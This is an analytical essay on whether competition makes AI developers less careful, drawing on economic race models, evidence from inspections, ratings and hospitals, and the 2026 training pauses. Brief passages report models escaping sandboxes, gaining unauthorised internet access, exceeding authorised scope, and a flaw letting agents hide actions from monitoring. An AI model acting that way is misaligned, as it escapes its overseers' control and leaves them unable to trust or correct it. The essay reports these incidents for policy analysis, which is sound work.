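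Closer races are therefore more dangerous in this model, and extra teams tend to make a race closer. If the capabilities of n teams are spread at random between 0 and 1, the best team's average lead over the next is 1/(n + 1). That lead falls from a third with two teams to a sixth with five, and the average risk of disaster rises from 67% to 83%.

These figures are for teams that regard a rival's safe success as no better than a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors call this hostility enmity, and the risk falls as enmity falls. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) suggests that a company might prefer a rival's victory to a disaster because coming second may not be so bad, and because a disaster may damage the wider economy, which the company cares about.

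In the 2016 model, when teams are hostile enough, learning about one another's capabilities makes the race more dangerous, because teams that discover they are level cut their safety precautions to almost nothing. Emery and colleagues show that this result depends on assuming that even the smallest lead guarantees a win. In their model, a team's chance of winning rises gradually with its lead, because luck also affects who makes a breakthrough. Sharing information then often makes the race safer, because teams that find they are far apart compete less.

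They also drop the assumption that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. The more the losers' systems matter, the higher the risk, partly because teams that are behind take less care and partly because each team relies on the others' caution.

### Racing for a prize that is not worth having

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Extra competitors are good for customers in most markets, but this result suggests that breaking up the large AI companies could make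 a catastrophe more likely.

They also find that above a critical market size, companies keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Wioletta Dziuda explains why in an article by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026). The other companies are racing anyway, and a catastrophe would also hit a company that stayed out, so that company may as well race and hope to win.

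An example with invented numbers shows how joining a race can be rational. Suppose safe AGI is worth 10 to whichever company builds it, a catastrophe is worth −30 to every company, and the risk of catastrophe is 40% whoever wins. AGI is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6 to the winner, so two companies would both be better off if neither built it. But if one goes ahead anyway, the other expects −12 by staying out, since it bears the risk with no chance of winning. If it joins and has an even chance of winning, it expects 3 − 12 = −9, so joining is the better choice.

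In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) considers two states racing to deploy AGI when the winner takes everything. Each state would suffer from a catastrophe whether it caused it or not, so the expected harm is the same whether it races or waits and does not affect its choice. Tan concludes that even smaller disasters along the way would not slow the race, because they would not change the prize.

The cancellation works only if a competitor's choice leaves the total risk unchanged. In the example, joining is still worthwhile if the extra competition raises the risk from 40% to 45%, but not if the risk rises above about 49%. A company that adds a lot to the danger therefore has a selfish reason to hold back, and with only two serious competitors, each might well add a lot. With twenty, each could correctly conclude that withdrawing would hardly change the risk.

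In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it raises the risk only when the market is above the critical size. With fewer competitors, a company may spend enough of the extra money on safety to lower the risk. Dziuda therefore doubts that restricting computing power always helps, and suggests that limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain may work better.

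### When to release a system

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study the timing of a release rather than the speed of development. In their model, two companies each have a system that may be unsafe, and each can release in the first or second of two periods. A company that releases in the first period learns at once whether its system is safe, and if it is not, pays for the harm and withdraws it. A company that waits can test its system privately and release it in the second period if the test finds nothing wrong. Waiting has a drawback, because a company that releases first, and alone, keeps more than half the market afterwards.

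Suppose two companies each have a system with a 55% chance of being unsafe. In each period, a safe system with the market to itself earns 1 and an unsafe one costs its maker 1. The systems are so alike that either both are safe or both are unsafe, and testing catches every unsafe system. Early release then loses money on average, and the companies learn nothing from it that they wouldn't learn from testing. If they decided together, both would wait, and each would expect a profit of 0.225. The table shows each company's expected profit when they decide separately, using the formulas of Choi and colleagues.

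| Early company's later market share | Rival waits: profit from releasing early / waiting | Rival releases early: profit from releasing early / waiting | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.260 / 0.225 | 0.175 / 0.090 | Both release early |
| 70% | 0.215 / 0.225 | 0.175 / 0.135 | Both release early or both wait |
| 60% | 0.170 / 0.225 | 0.175 / 0.180 | Both wait |

When the early company keeps 80% of the market, each company does better by releasing early whatever its rival does, and each ends up with 0.175 instead of 0.225. At 70%, a company releases early only if it expects its rival to. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the fear of missing out, which they find makes premature release possible in a much wider range of cases. The race disappears when the early company keeps only 60%.

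The similarity of the two systems also matters. If their risks were independent, both companies could end up waiting even at 80%. A company gains from an early lead only if its rival later produces a safe system too, which is more likely when the systems are alike. This is a realistic worry because many AI products are built on the same few models.

Competition can also make companies release later than is best for them. Suppose the chance that the systems are unsafe is 60%, the test catches only 80% of unsafe systems, and the early company keeps 60% of the market. Each company would expect a payoff of 0.100 if both released early and 0.092 if both waited. But a company whose rival releases early expects 0.160 by waiting, because it learns from the rival's experience whether its own system is safe. Each therefore waits for the other to release first, so neither releases early.

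That delay costs the companies money but may benefit the public. Choi and colleagues find that when the harm to society is large, welfare is generally highest if neither company releases early. Here the two gaps have opposite effects, and competition leads to a safer outcome than an agreement between the companies would.

Both outcomes can occur even when systems are more likely to be safe than unsafe. The chance of an unsafe system is above 50% in these examples because such a system costs its maker no more than a safe one earns. If an unsafe system cost nine times what a safe one earns, early release would lose money on average once the chance of an unsafe system passed 10%. A more serious limitation is that companies in the model can always withdraw an unsafe system and stop the harm. This is reasonably accurate for a faulty product, but not for a published AI model that anyone can copy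 or a system that its developer can no longer control.

### How fast to go when danger builds up

A model of a single decision about speed or release leaves out much of what happens in a long race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies from the point at which AI can automate machine-learning engineering to the point at which it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. In the model, safety knowledge builds up over time, so companies are better prepared if they reach the end point later. A catastrophe at any company puts them all out of business.

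Gan works out how much a month's delay must reduce the total hazard, meaning the risk added up over the whole period, before a company will accept it. Three companies bound by a common rule would accept an extra month if it cut the hazard by 0.25 percentage points, enough to make up for later profits. A company deciding alone requires a cut of 0.75 points, because it counts only a third of the hazard that its speed creates and the other two bear the rest. The risk of losing the prize to a rival raises the required cut to 8.3 points. The table gives some of the results.

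| Case | Length of the period in months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five companies racing | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three companies racing | 18 | 75% |
| Two companies racing | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three companies, speed half as important to winning | 29.4 | 49% |
| Three companies, speed irrelevant to winning | 55 | 12% |
| Three companies under a common rule | 69 | 6% |

These figures are assumptions and calculations based on them, not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into research. He then calculated how much being first would have to matter for that to be a sensible choice. The model therefore shows how strong the motive would need to be if companies were racing for the prize, but it can't show that they are.

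The common rule in Gan's table closes only the racing gap. It maximises the companies' joint profit without counting what customers gain or outsiders lose, so 69 months could be too long or too short for the public.

Gan also finds that companies would slow to the pace of the common rule if each published every research finding immediately. None could then get ahead, and each would bear the full hazard its research added. He acknowledges that real companies publish late and keep some research private. Foreign rivals can also read what they publish. The model treats catastrophe as a failure to control AI, so it leaves out people who would deliberately misuse the published findings.

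*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time in response to each other. Safety research advances steadily, and disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced company gets ahead of it. A company's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. When the risk is low, the companies race. When it is high, keeping pace with safety research is stable and constant racing is not. At intermediate risk, either can happen, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

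The companies' idea of a low risk may be very different from the public's. Suppose that at full speed a company's own progress raises its profit by 30% a year and its rival's progress lowers it by 20%, so profits grow by 10% a year if both race. If safety research advances half as fast as the companies can, keeping pace with it gives them 5% growth. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, the two companies would jointly prefer to race unless the risk of disaster exceeds the equivalent of about 5% a year. At 4% a year, the chance of disaster within a decade is about one in three, yet both would race even if they could sign a binding contract to slow down. In the model, they lose only their profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies that counted some of the harm to society would find it easier to hold back.

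A company can respond to a rival only if it knows what the rival is doing. Restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities before releasing them, because a company can build a longer lead before its rival reacts. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models a race in which a company that stops can't start again. In the model, slow detection can lead both companies to race until disaster is certain. If each company sees at once when the other has stopped, and both know that the other is rational, they always stop by a definite point.

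Armstrong and his co-authors reached the opposite conclusion about information because the teams in their model choose once and can't react. AI companies release new systems every few months and watch one another closely, so the later models are a better guide on this point. Even in those models, transparency doesn't always help. If companies trust each other only moderately, somewhat faster detection can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first, when they might otherwise both have stopped at once.

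### Do speed and safety compete?

Most of these models assume that safety slows a company down, which is reasonable for computing power and staff because a company can't use them for two things at once. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes that companies that follow safety procedures pay an extra cost at every step and also advance more slowly. Unlike the other models, it also assumes that an unsafe company endangers only itself. Under that assumption, a company might still skip safety procedures to win, but it would have no reason to fear its rivals' carelessness, and the argument that a bystander suffers anyway would fail.

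Some safety work makes a product better. A bank will pay more for a system that rarely makes mistakes, so a developer that reduces errors may gain on its rivals. Customers have much less reason to pay for a safeguard that stops other people from using the model to attack a hospital. So speed and safety should conflict most over harms to people who aren't customers. A company could truthfully report that it was spending more on safety each year while neglecting the kind that matters most to the public.

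A race can also reduce safety when companies do not cut their safety research. In Gan's main comparison, every company keeps 5% of its computing power for safety research whether it races or not. Racing is more dangerous because capable systems arrive before that research has time to produce results. When Gan raises the share to 25% for every company, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 53.6%, partly because the companies respond by racing faster.

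This mechanism depends on safety knowledge growing during the delay. If it did not, slowing down would only lengthen the time people were exposed to dangerous systems. In Gan's model, racing companies would then not choose to slow down, and a common rule would not require them to. Someone who thinks researchers can make AI safe only by studying the most advanced systems should therefore expect less benefit from a slower pace than these models predict.

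### Does being first pay?

Most of the racing gap would disappear if there were no advantage to being first. Choi and colleagues offer several reasons to expect a large first-mover advantage in AI. Users' questions and corrections provide data that improves a model, which attracts more users. A company with the best model can use it to write code and develop the next one faster. Customers whose AI agents have learned their habits find it hard to switch. The most advanced models are also becoming so expensive to develop that the market may support fewer and fewer companies.

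The last of these is really an argument about size, since a late entrant with enough money could also afford to train the largest models. The data argument is also open to doubt. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that Hagiu and Wright (2025) expect the effect to be weaker when rivals can get the same data, or when more data soon stops improving a model much. Both conditions seem plausible for ordinary questions that every chatbot receives by the million, but less so for unusual or specialised requests, which a company with few users may hardly ever see.

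In Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?*, the economist Jason Furman says that the race is constant and has no finish line. People joined Facebook because their friends were on it, but they don't need to use the same chatbot as their friends, and switching between ChatGPT and Claude is still fairly easy. He also thinks it is almost impossible to stop knowledge from spreading between competitors. He suggests that as models improve, fewer customers may need the best one, much as few drivers need a car that can do 500 miles an hour.

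Furman's argument is persuasive for today's chatbots but weaker for agents that a company has built into its daily work, which are the products Choi and colleagues mean when they discuss switching costs. The strongest argument against Furman is that AI speeds up AI research, so a small lead could grow. Whether it does depends on how quickly rivals can copy what the leader learns, which is still unsettled.

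However, companies race for what they expect to gain, and they may be wrong about it. Furman himself observes that AI companies' valuations and investment are what one would expect if they hoped for a winner-take-most market. If he is right and they are mistaken, they will still race just as hard until they find out.

A race can be dangerous even when being ahead doesn't give a company an overwhelming advantage. In Gan's main case, a company a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with a third if all three are level. Halving the importance of speed lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. The risk in the simple contest also depends on how much speed matters. If a company's chance of winning depends on the square root of its speed, so that going faster helps less, the risk with two companies falls from 33% to 20%. If it depends on the square,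 the risk rises to 50%.

A race without a finish line also gives companies repeated chances to respond to one another. In Fudenberg and Koh's work on pacing, companies can hold back now because each faces the threat that both will race later. That threat is absent from a single race for a decisive prize, because the loser has no later round in which to retaliate.

Furman concedes an exception for cybersecurity and military uses, where having the second-best system "just may not work". If so, the pressure to be first would remain strongest for systems that can harm outsiders by breaking into their computers.

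## Is there evidence that competition lowers safety?

The models in the previous section explain why competition could make AI developers less careful, but their numbers are assumptions. Economists have measured the effect of competition in older industries by comparing places where firms gained rivals with places where they didn't. In some industries competition made firms less honest, but in at least one it may have saved lives.

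### Emissions tests for cars

New York State requires drivers to have their cars tested for faults that increase pollution, and it licenses private garages to do the testing. Because the state fixes the price, a garage can't attract customers by charging less, but it can by passing cars that ought to fail. The driver then avoids a repair bill, while everyone nearby breathes the exhaust.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million car tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year, which matters to a garage that also sells repairs. The study found that one more rival within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, raised a station's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after allowing for the area, the year and each car's model, age and mileage. Since 7% of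 cars failed on average, that is roughly one in 80 of the cars that would otherwise have failed.

The effect is small, and stations in crowded areas may differ from isolated ones in ways the data don't record. But other patterns suggest cheating. Pass rates did not rise with the number of rivals at the 442 stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police force or a utility.

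Each extra rival station raised the pass rate of cars from model year 2000 or earlier by 0.25 percentage points, but had almost no effect on newer cars, which are harder to cheat with. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes just before the test, but this also resets the car's self-checks. The rules let the older cars take the test with two of those checks incomplete, while newer cars may have only one. Stations less than a year old, which most needed customers, responded to rivals about four times as strongly as established ones.

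The first rival may lower safety much more than later ones. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, studied car inspections in Chile, where the government decides how many firms may operate in each local market, and about half of the markets have only one. They followed the same cars and firms before and after the government increased the number of firms in 13 markets. At existing firms, the pass rate for the emissions test rose by about 5 points from 90%, so they rejected about half as many polluting cars as before. The rise was largest where a monopoly ended.

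Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which already had several competing firms, and also found almost no effect. New York's figure may therefore be small because most of the damage from competition had already happened. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier research that supports this, estimating that 20% to 50% of cars that should fail are passed fraudulently.

Barahona and colleagues also found that air pollution rose by about 20% after a new firm arrived, but this is harder to accept. They cite research in California that found no measurable effect on air quality when drivers repaired cars that had failed. The Chilean government also added firms mainly where the number of cars was growing, which would increase pollution anyway. The change in pass rates is better evidence because it compares each car with itself.

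Chilean firms also inspect brakes and other safety equipment. Competition raised pass rates on these inspections by about 5 points too, but Barahona and colleagues found no increase in accidents. They suggest that drivers notice mechanical problems later and repair them, or drive more carefully until they do. The study could also have missed a small effect, because accidents have many causes. Still, drivers who pass the test have a strong reason to fix bad brakes but very little reason to fix a dirty exhaust.

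### Credit ratings

A company that issues bonds usually pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay its debts, and investors read the rating for free. The company wants a high rating, whether or not it is accurate. Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated this business. Their competitor Fitch then grew from issuing less than a tenth of the ratings in a typical industry in 1997 to about a third by 2007.

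*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compared industries where Fitch grew quickly with those where it grew slowly. When Fitch's market share was 14 percentage points higher, the established agencies' ratings rose by the equivalent of one step, such as from A− to A, for one company in five. After further controls for each company's finances, the figure fell to about one in nine and the statistical evidence weakened.

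Ratings also became worse at predicting default. Where Fitch's share was low, companies that Standard & Poor's rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated safe enough for cautious investors, compared with 2.2 times where Fitch's share was high.

Becker and Milbourn's preferred explanation is that rating agencies protect their reputations to earn future profits, and competition shrinks those profits. An inaccurate rating is also slow to damage an agency's reputation, because the bond may not mature for 10 or 20 years. They contrast this with research on stock analysts, whose forecasts seem to improve with competition. Stock analysts make short-term predictions, and their income comes indirectly from the investors who use those predictions.

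But the result is disputed. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) reports no relation between Fitch's share and ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. For example, Fitch might have grown most in industries whose companies had become safer in ways their accounts didn't show. Becker and Milbourn had tried to exclude such explanations, partly by using only the growth they could predict from Fitch's share in 1995. Because the two analyses conflict, credit ratings are weaker evidence than car inspections.

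### Hospitals

In 2006, England's National Health Service (NHS) began letting patients choose their hospital for planned treatment. Treatment was free to patients and hospitals earned a fixed price for each patient, so hospitals could attract more patients only by offering better or faster care. Patients could compare waiting times and, from 2007, read about the quality of care on a public website.

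The American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016) summarises Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper's study of the reform. They found that 30-day survival after a heart attack was 2.3 percentage points higher at the hospitals facing the most competition from nearby rivals than at those facing the least, and they detected no rise in spending.

Later work with more data is less encouraging. Gaynor and his co-authors had compared one year before the reform with one year after it. *Heterogeneous effects of patient choice and hospital competition on mortality* (Moscelli, Gravelle and colleagues, 2018) followed individual patients from 2002 to 2010 and allowed for the type of heart attack or stroke they had. It found that the reform lowered deaths after hip fractures by 0.62 percentage points, compared with an average death rate of 3.5%. That estimate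 was barely statistically significant, and the effects on deaths from heart attacks and strokes were not significant. At best, competition reduced deaths only after hip fractures, but there is no sign that it caused more deaths.

An ambulance patient doesn't choose a hospital, so hospitals weren't competing for the people whose deaths these studies counted. If competition helped these patients, it did so indirectly. When a hospital improves its management or buys a scanner to attract patients for planned operations, emergency patients can benefit too.

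Competition had a different result in the same health service in the 1990s, when hospitals competed mainly on price and little information about quality was available. In *Competition and quality*, Propper, Burgess and Gossage found that this competition shortened waiting times, which buyers could see much more easily than death rates, but raised heart-attack mortality.

### Why the results differ

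| Market | What customers could easily compare | Who suffered from poor quality | Effect of more competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car emissions tests | Whether the car passed | People who breathed the exhaust | More false passes |
| Credit ratings | How high the rating was | Investors, who did not pay for it | Higher and less accurate ratings, though disputed |
| English hospitals in the 1990s | Price and waiting time | Patients | Shorter waits but higher heart-attack mortality |
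| English hospitals after 2006 | Waiting time and some measures of quality | Patients | Fewer deaths after hip fractures, uncertain effects otherwise |

Competition improves what customers can see and care about. Drivers knew what they were getting from a lenient garage, but the harm fell on other people. Patients in the 1990s suffered the harm themselves, but neither they nor those who bought care for them could easily tell which hospital was safer. Safety seems to improve only when the person choosing both bears the harm and can recognise it.

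This fits the earlier argument that an AI race should mainly weaken the safeguards that protect people other than customers. A company that buys a coding agent will notice if it deletes files, but can't easily see whether the developer spent two weeks or two months checking that the model won't help someone make a weapon. The company will also notice if a safeguard refuses a legitimate request, so it may prefer a developer with looser safeguards, just as a car owner may prefer a less strict garage.

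The hospital studies suggest some reason to be less pessimistic. Some of the work that keeps an agent within its customer's instructions may also stop it from breaking into a stranger's computer, just as a scanner bought for one group of patients can help another. The credit rating record is less reassuring, because the worst AI harms may also take years to appear, if they appear at all. Outside evaluators chosen and paid by AI developers would face the same temptation as the garages.

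### Safety promises that depend on rivals

The clearest evidence that competition affects safety decisions in AI is in the companies' own policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will manage the risks of more capable models. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, but Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped it. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles the race model of Armstrong and his co-authors, in which a team with a larger lead can take more precautions.

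Other developers had already said that their safety measures might depend on what rivals did. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

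Anthropic's October 2024 policy also allowed for lower safeguards if a rival was already creating a serious risk, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. This reasoning has the same weakness as Tan's argument about states racing to deploy AGI, because several companies that reason this way may together add a lot.

These clauses show that companies expect their rivals' behaviour to influence their own standards, but not that any company has lowered a safeguard for this reason. If a company withdraws a promise it would never have kept, the level of safety stays the same.

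### Shorter tests

Testing time comes closer to measuring what companies do. The Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, down from months. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one said that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. People familiar with the process linked the change to pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

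Both accounts could be true. Barahona and colleagues had the same difficulty in Chile, where inspections became 26% shorter after a rival arrived. They could not tell from the shorter times alone whether firms were serving drivers faster or looking at cars less carefully, but they could compare the times with pass rates. An equivalent check for AI would count the dangerous faults that testers missed and others found after release, and would need to adjust for later models being more capable and more widely used.

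### The pauses of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, several companies stopped work that competition should have pushed them to continue. OpenAI said in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources into safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

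In September, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models that month, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Reuters then reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope during internal tests.

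These examples show that racing leaves companies some room for restraint. That is consistent with the models in the previous section, which predict only that companies stop less than they would if they decided together. In Gan's main comparison, racing companies finish 51 months sooner than they would under a common rule, and two pauses of a couple of weeks each would hardly narrow that gap.

The pauses also don't establish that the companies were counting harm to outsiders, because a purely selfish company might have paused too. A developer whose agents escape may lose control of its own systems, face lawsuits and frighten off customers. Releasing the shelved model, for example, might have driven away OpenAI's buyers, since an agent that exceeds its authority is dangerous to the business that deploys it. Anthropic's halt to its cybersecurity tests is a better example of restraint for the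 sake of outsiders, because the tests had harmed organisations that weren't its customers. But those victims were identifiable and the breaches were public, which isn't true of most of the harms that worry people about AI.

The timing of OpenAI's September pause is a small clue to its motives. The company resumed training on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause therefore began on about 20 September, some days before OpenAI published its account of the incident. Bad publicity can't be the whole explanation, though the company may have expected the incident to become known. Conscience, fear of legal trouble and ordinary concern for security would all fit these dates.

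There is no comparison group for frontier AI developers. In Chile, new firms entered some markets and not others, so Barahona and colleagues could estimate what would have happened without the new firms. Frontier developers all compete in much the same market at the same time, so nobody can observe how long OpenAI would have paused, or how long Anthropic would have tested its models, without rivals.

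The companies also supply most of the evidence about themselves. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes one partial exception. METR and Redwood Research, which had reviewed OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year, reported several new weaknesses in October. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organizations it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified the fixes.

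If developers published when they began and finished each safety test, researchers could see, even without a comparison group, whether tests became shorter when a rival was about to release a model. If tests for harm to outsiders became shorter while reliability tests did not, that would be strong evidence that competition was responsible.

### Did rivals gain from the September pause?

OpenAI spent the pause strengthening its security and blocking internet access. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. Some of this work helped outsiders. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a common tool for compressing data, that could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers have since released updated versions.

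Meanwhile, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, according to Reuters, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, according to 9to5Google. Both companies must have done most of the work before OpenAI paused, so neither launch shows that the pause helped them. Any benefit to them would appear later, through contracts OpenAI lost or a delayed OpenAI model, and an 11-day pause may be too short to have a visible effect. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra could cost OpenAI more, because customers who want a more capable agent can look for one elsewhere.

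## How far is AI risk like pollution?

Even if competition makes AI developers less careful, the remedies that worked on factory smoke may not suit AI. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an online essay by a free-market economist, describes how the remedies weaken as pollution spreads. Neighbours can bargain with a noisy bakery, but cleaning a city's air takes a government. Controlling pollution that crosses the world takes agreement between governments, and if the damage comes much later, politicians have little reason to act now. The largest AI risks are global and possibly delayed, and people disagree about whether they exist.

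AI is a little beyond climate change on that scale, but some of the differences between AI risk and pollution are differences in kind. For example, a factory owner can avoid his own smoke by living upwind, but an AI developer could not escape human extinction.

### Developers would suffer too

Matthew Barnett argued in a 2025 comment on the essay *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* that developers can't push extinction onto outsiders "the way a factory dumps effluent into a river", because their founders and staff would die too and their shares would be worthless. They therefore already bear part of the risk.

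By a rough estimate, an AI company's staff and major owners would bear about one part in 5,300 of the cost of an extinction risk the company creates. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses the value of about $10 million that American policymakers put on a life, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 to a person. If a company is worth $1 trillion and has 50,000 staff and major owners, a 1% risk of extinction would cost them $15 billion, made up of $5 billion for the risk to their lives and $10 billion for 1% of the company's value. The same risk would cost the world's 8 billion people $80 trillion, assuming a lower average of $1 million a life because people in poorer countries can afford to pay less for safety.

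If releasing a model early adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk, the cost is $1.5 billion to the company's people and $8 trillion to the world. A company that expected to gain $2 billion from the early release would go ahead.

A developer that bore only one part in 5,300 of the harm would still make the same choice as the public if it also received one part in 5,300 of the benefit. Barnett relies on something like this, because he expects the main benefits, such as higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs, to reach almost everyone. That may be true of AI as a whole, but a company that moves faster than its rivals gains mostly profit and market share, and it keeps far more than one part in 5,300 of those.

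Fear of dying may still be enough to deter the few people who make the decisions. A founder with a fortune of $1 billion might value her life at much more than $10 million, because extra money would add little to her life. Say she would give up $100 million to avoid a 1% risk of dying. She would then refuse to take a 1% risk of extinction for any gain below $100 million. But at the same rate she would accept a 0.1% risk for any gain above $10 million, even though that risk means an expected loss of 8 million lives among everyone else. Fear of death should stop a sane executive from taking a large risk that she recognises, but it is a weak defence against small risks.

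Ambition can motivate risky AI development as much as money can. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* describes someone who values humanity's future a lot, but less than ten times as much as her career, so she would rather run a 1% risk of extinction than call off her project. Rivalry makes this worse. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that two competitors who each fully account for their own ruin will still release too early, because each ignores the other's ruin and so counts only half the total harm.

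The prospect of extinction might even make people less careful. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that people who fear extinction have a reason to consume early. Someone who expects only her own death may still save for her children, but extinction would kill them too. This argument is most convincing for people who can do nothing about the risk, unlike a chief executive.

Barnett explains the apparent race by arguing that companies disagree about the odds and that each chooses the pace it thinks best. If he is right, few of them should want a rule that slows everyone down. Hassabis and Amodei have said they would prefer a shared pause, which is weak evidence against his explanation.

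Because AI developers are themselves exposed to the danger, information is a stronger remedy than it is for smoke. A factory owner has no selfish reason to burn less coal when he learns that his smoke is killing people downwind, but an executive who learns that her next model may well escape control has a strong selfish reason to delay it. Research that makes the danger clearer could therefore change behaviour without any new law, at least where the danger turns out to be large.

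### Leaders and followers

A thousand cars produce roughly a thousand times the exhaust of one, so a charge per unit of exhaust works well. Much of the risk from AI doesn't grow in proportion to the number of companies. The first company to train a model with a dangerous new ability exposes the world to a new risk, and the next company to reach the same level adds less risk.

Suppose five companies reach that level one after another. The first adds 1 percentage point to the risk of catastrophe and each of the four followers adds 0.1, for a total of 1.4. If all five used the same amount of computing power, a tax on computing power set to cover the total risk would charge each company for 0.28 points. The leader would pay for 28% of the risk it added, and each follower would pay for nearly three times the risk it added.

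The leader's share can be smaller than this suggests. If a rival was only a month behind, the leader brought the danger forward by a month rather than creating it alone. Followers also add risk indirectly by making the race closer.

The risk of misuse may depend little on which developer reaches a capability first, because a criminal needs only one model that is capable enough and poorly protected. A later developer that publishes its model for anyone to copy could do more harm than an earlier one that kept the same abilities behind strict safeguards. The case for focusing on the frontier is therefore strongest for dangers that appear during development, such as loss of control, and for abilities that no existing model has.

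A remedy for those dangers should depend on how far a model goes beyond the best one already in use, and not just on its size. A fixed size threshold would soon catch models that add little new risk. The small number of frontier developers also weakens the usual argument for a price. A fuel tax lets drivers decide how much to drive because officials can't inspect millions of cars and decide for each one, but officials could inspect the work of five or ten AI companies directly. The usual argument for a price still holds for emissions from data centres, which add up by the tonne.

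### No damage record and no second attempt

In the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), Andrew Leigh, a minister and former economics professor, compares extinction with house fires. A house has about a 1 in 300 chance of catching fire each year, so insurers can set premiums and governments can decide how many firefighters to employ, but there is no comparable record for estimating the chance of human extinction.

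The main obstacle to taxing AI risk like pollution is that nobody knows how much a particular act changes the odds of disaster. Governments already put a monetary value on a life. At an average of $1 million a life, the death of everyone alive would cost $8,000 trillion. The tax on a training run that added a 1 in 10,000 chance of this should be $800 billion, and the tax on one that added a 1 in a billion chance should be $8 million. Officials have no data from which to determine which probability is closer to the truth.

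Even rough numbers can show that society should spend more on safety. Jones finds that spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing AI's existential risk is worthwhile in most of the cases he tries, even when he ignores future generations. Under his baseline assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of national income, falling to 8.3% if the risk is 0.5% instead of 1%. It can be zero when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. Estimates like these may justify a research budget, but a tax office couldn't use them to decide what to charge one company for one model.

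Extinction also differs from other disasters because nothing recovers afterwards. The Australian Treasury lecture expresses this with a standard formula for welfare:

W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) · u(cₜ) · Sₜ dt

Here E is the expected value, u(cₜ) is people's wellbeing from consumption in year t, and ρ is the rate at which the calculation discounts the future. Sₜ is 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction.

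Suppose wellbeing is worth 100 a year. At a discount rate of 5%, a disaster that halves it for ten years causes a loss of about 390, and extinction causes a loss of 2,000, or five times as much. At 1%, the losses are about 480 and 10,000, so the loss from extinction is 21 times as large. Leigh thinks high rates are indefensible when lives are at stake, because at 5% one life today counts for more than 8 billion lives in 500 years. Someone who gives no weight to people not yet born would reject the larger ratio, but would still count the deaths of everyone alive.

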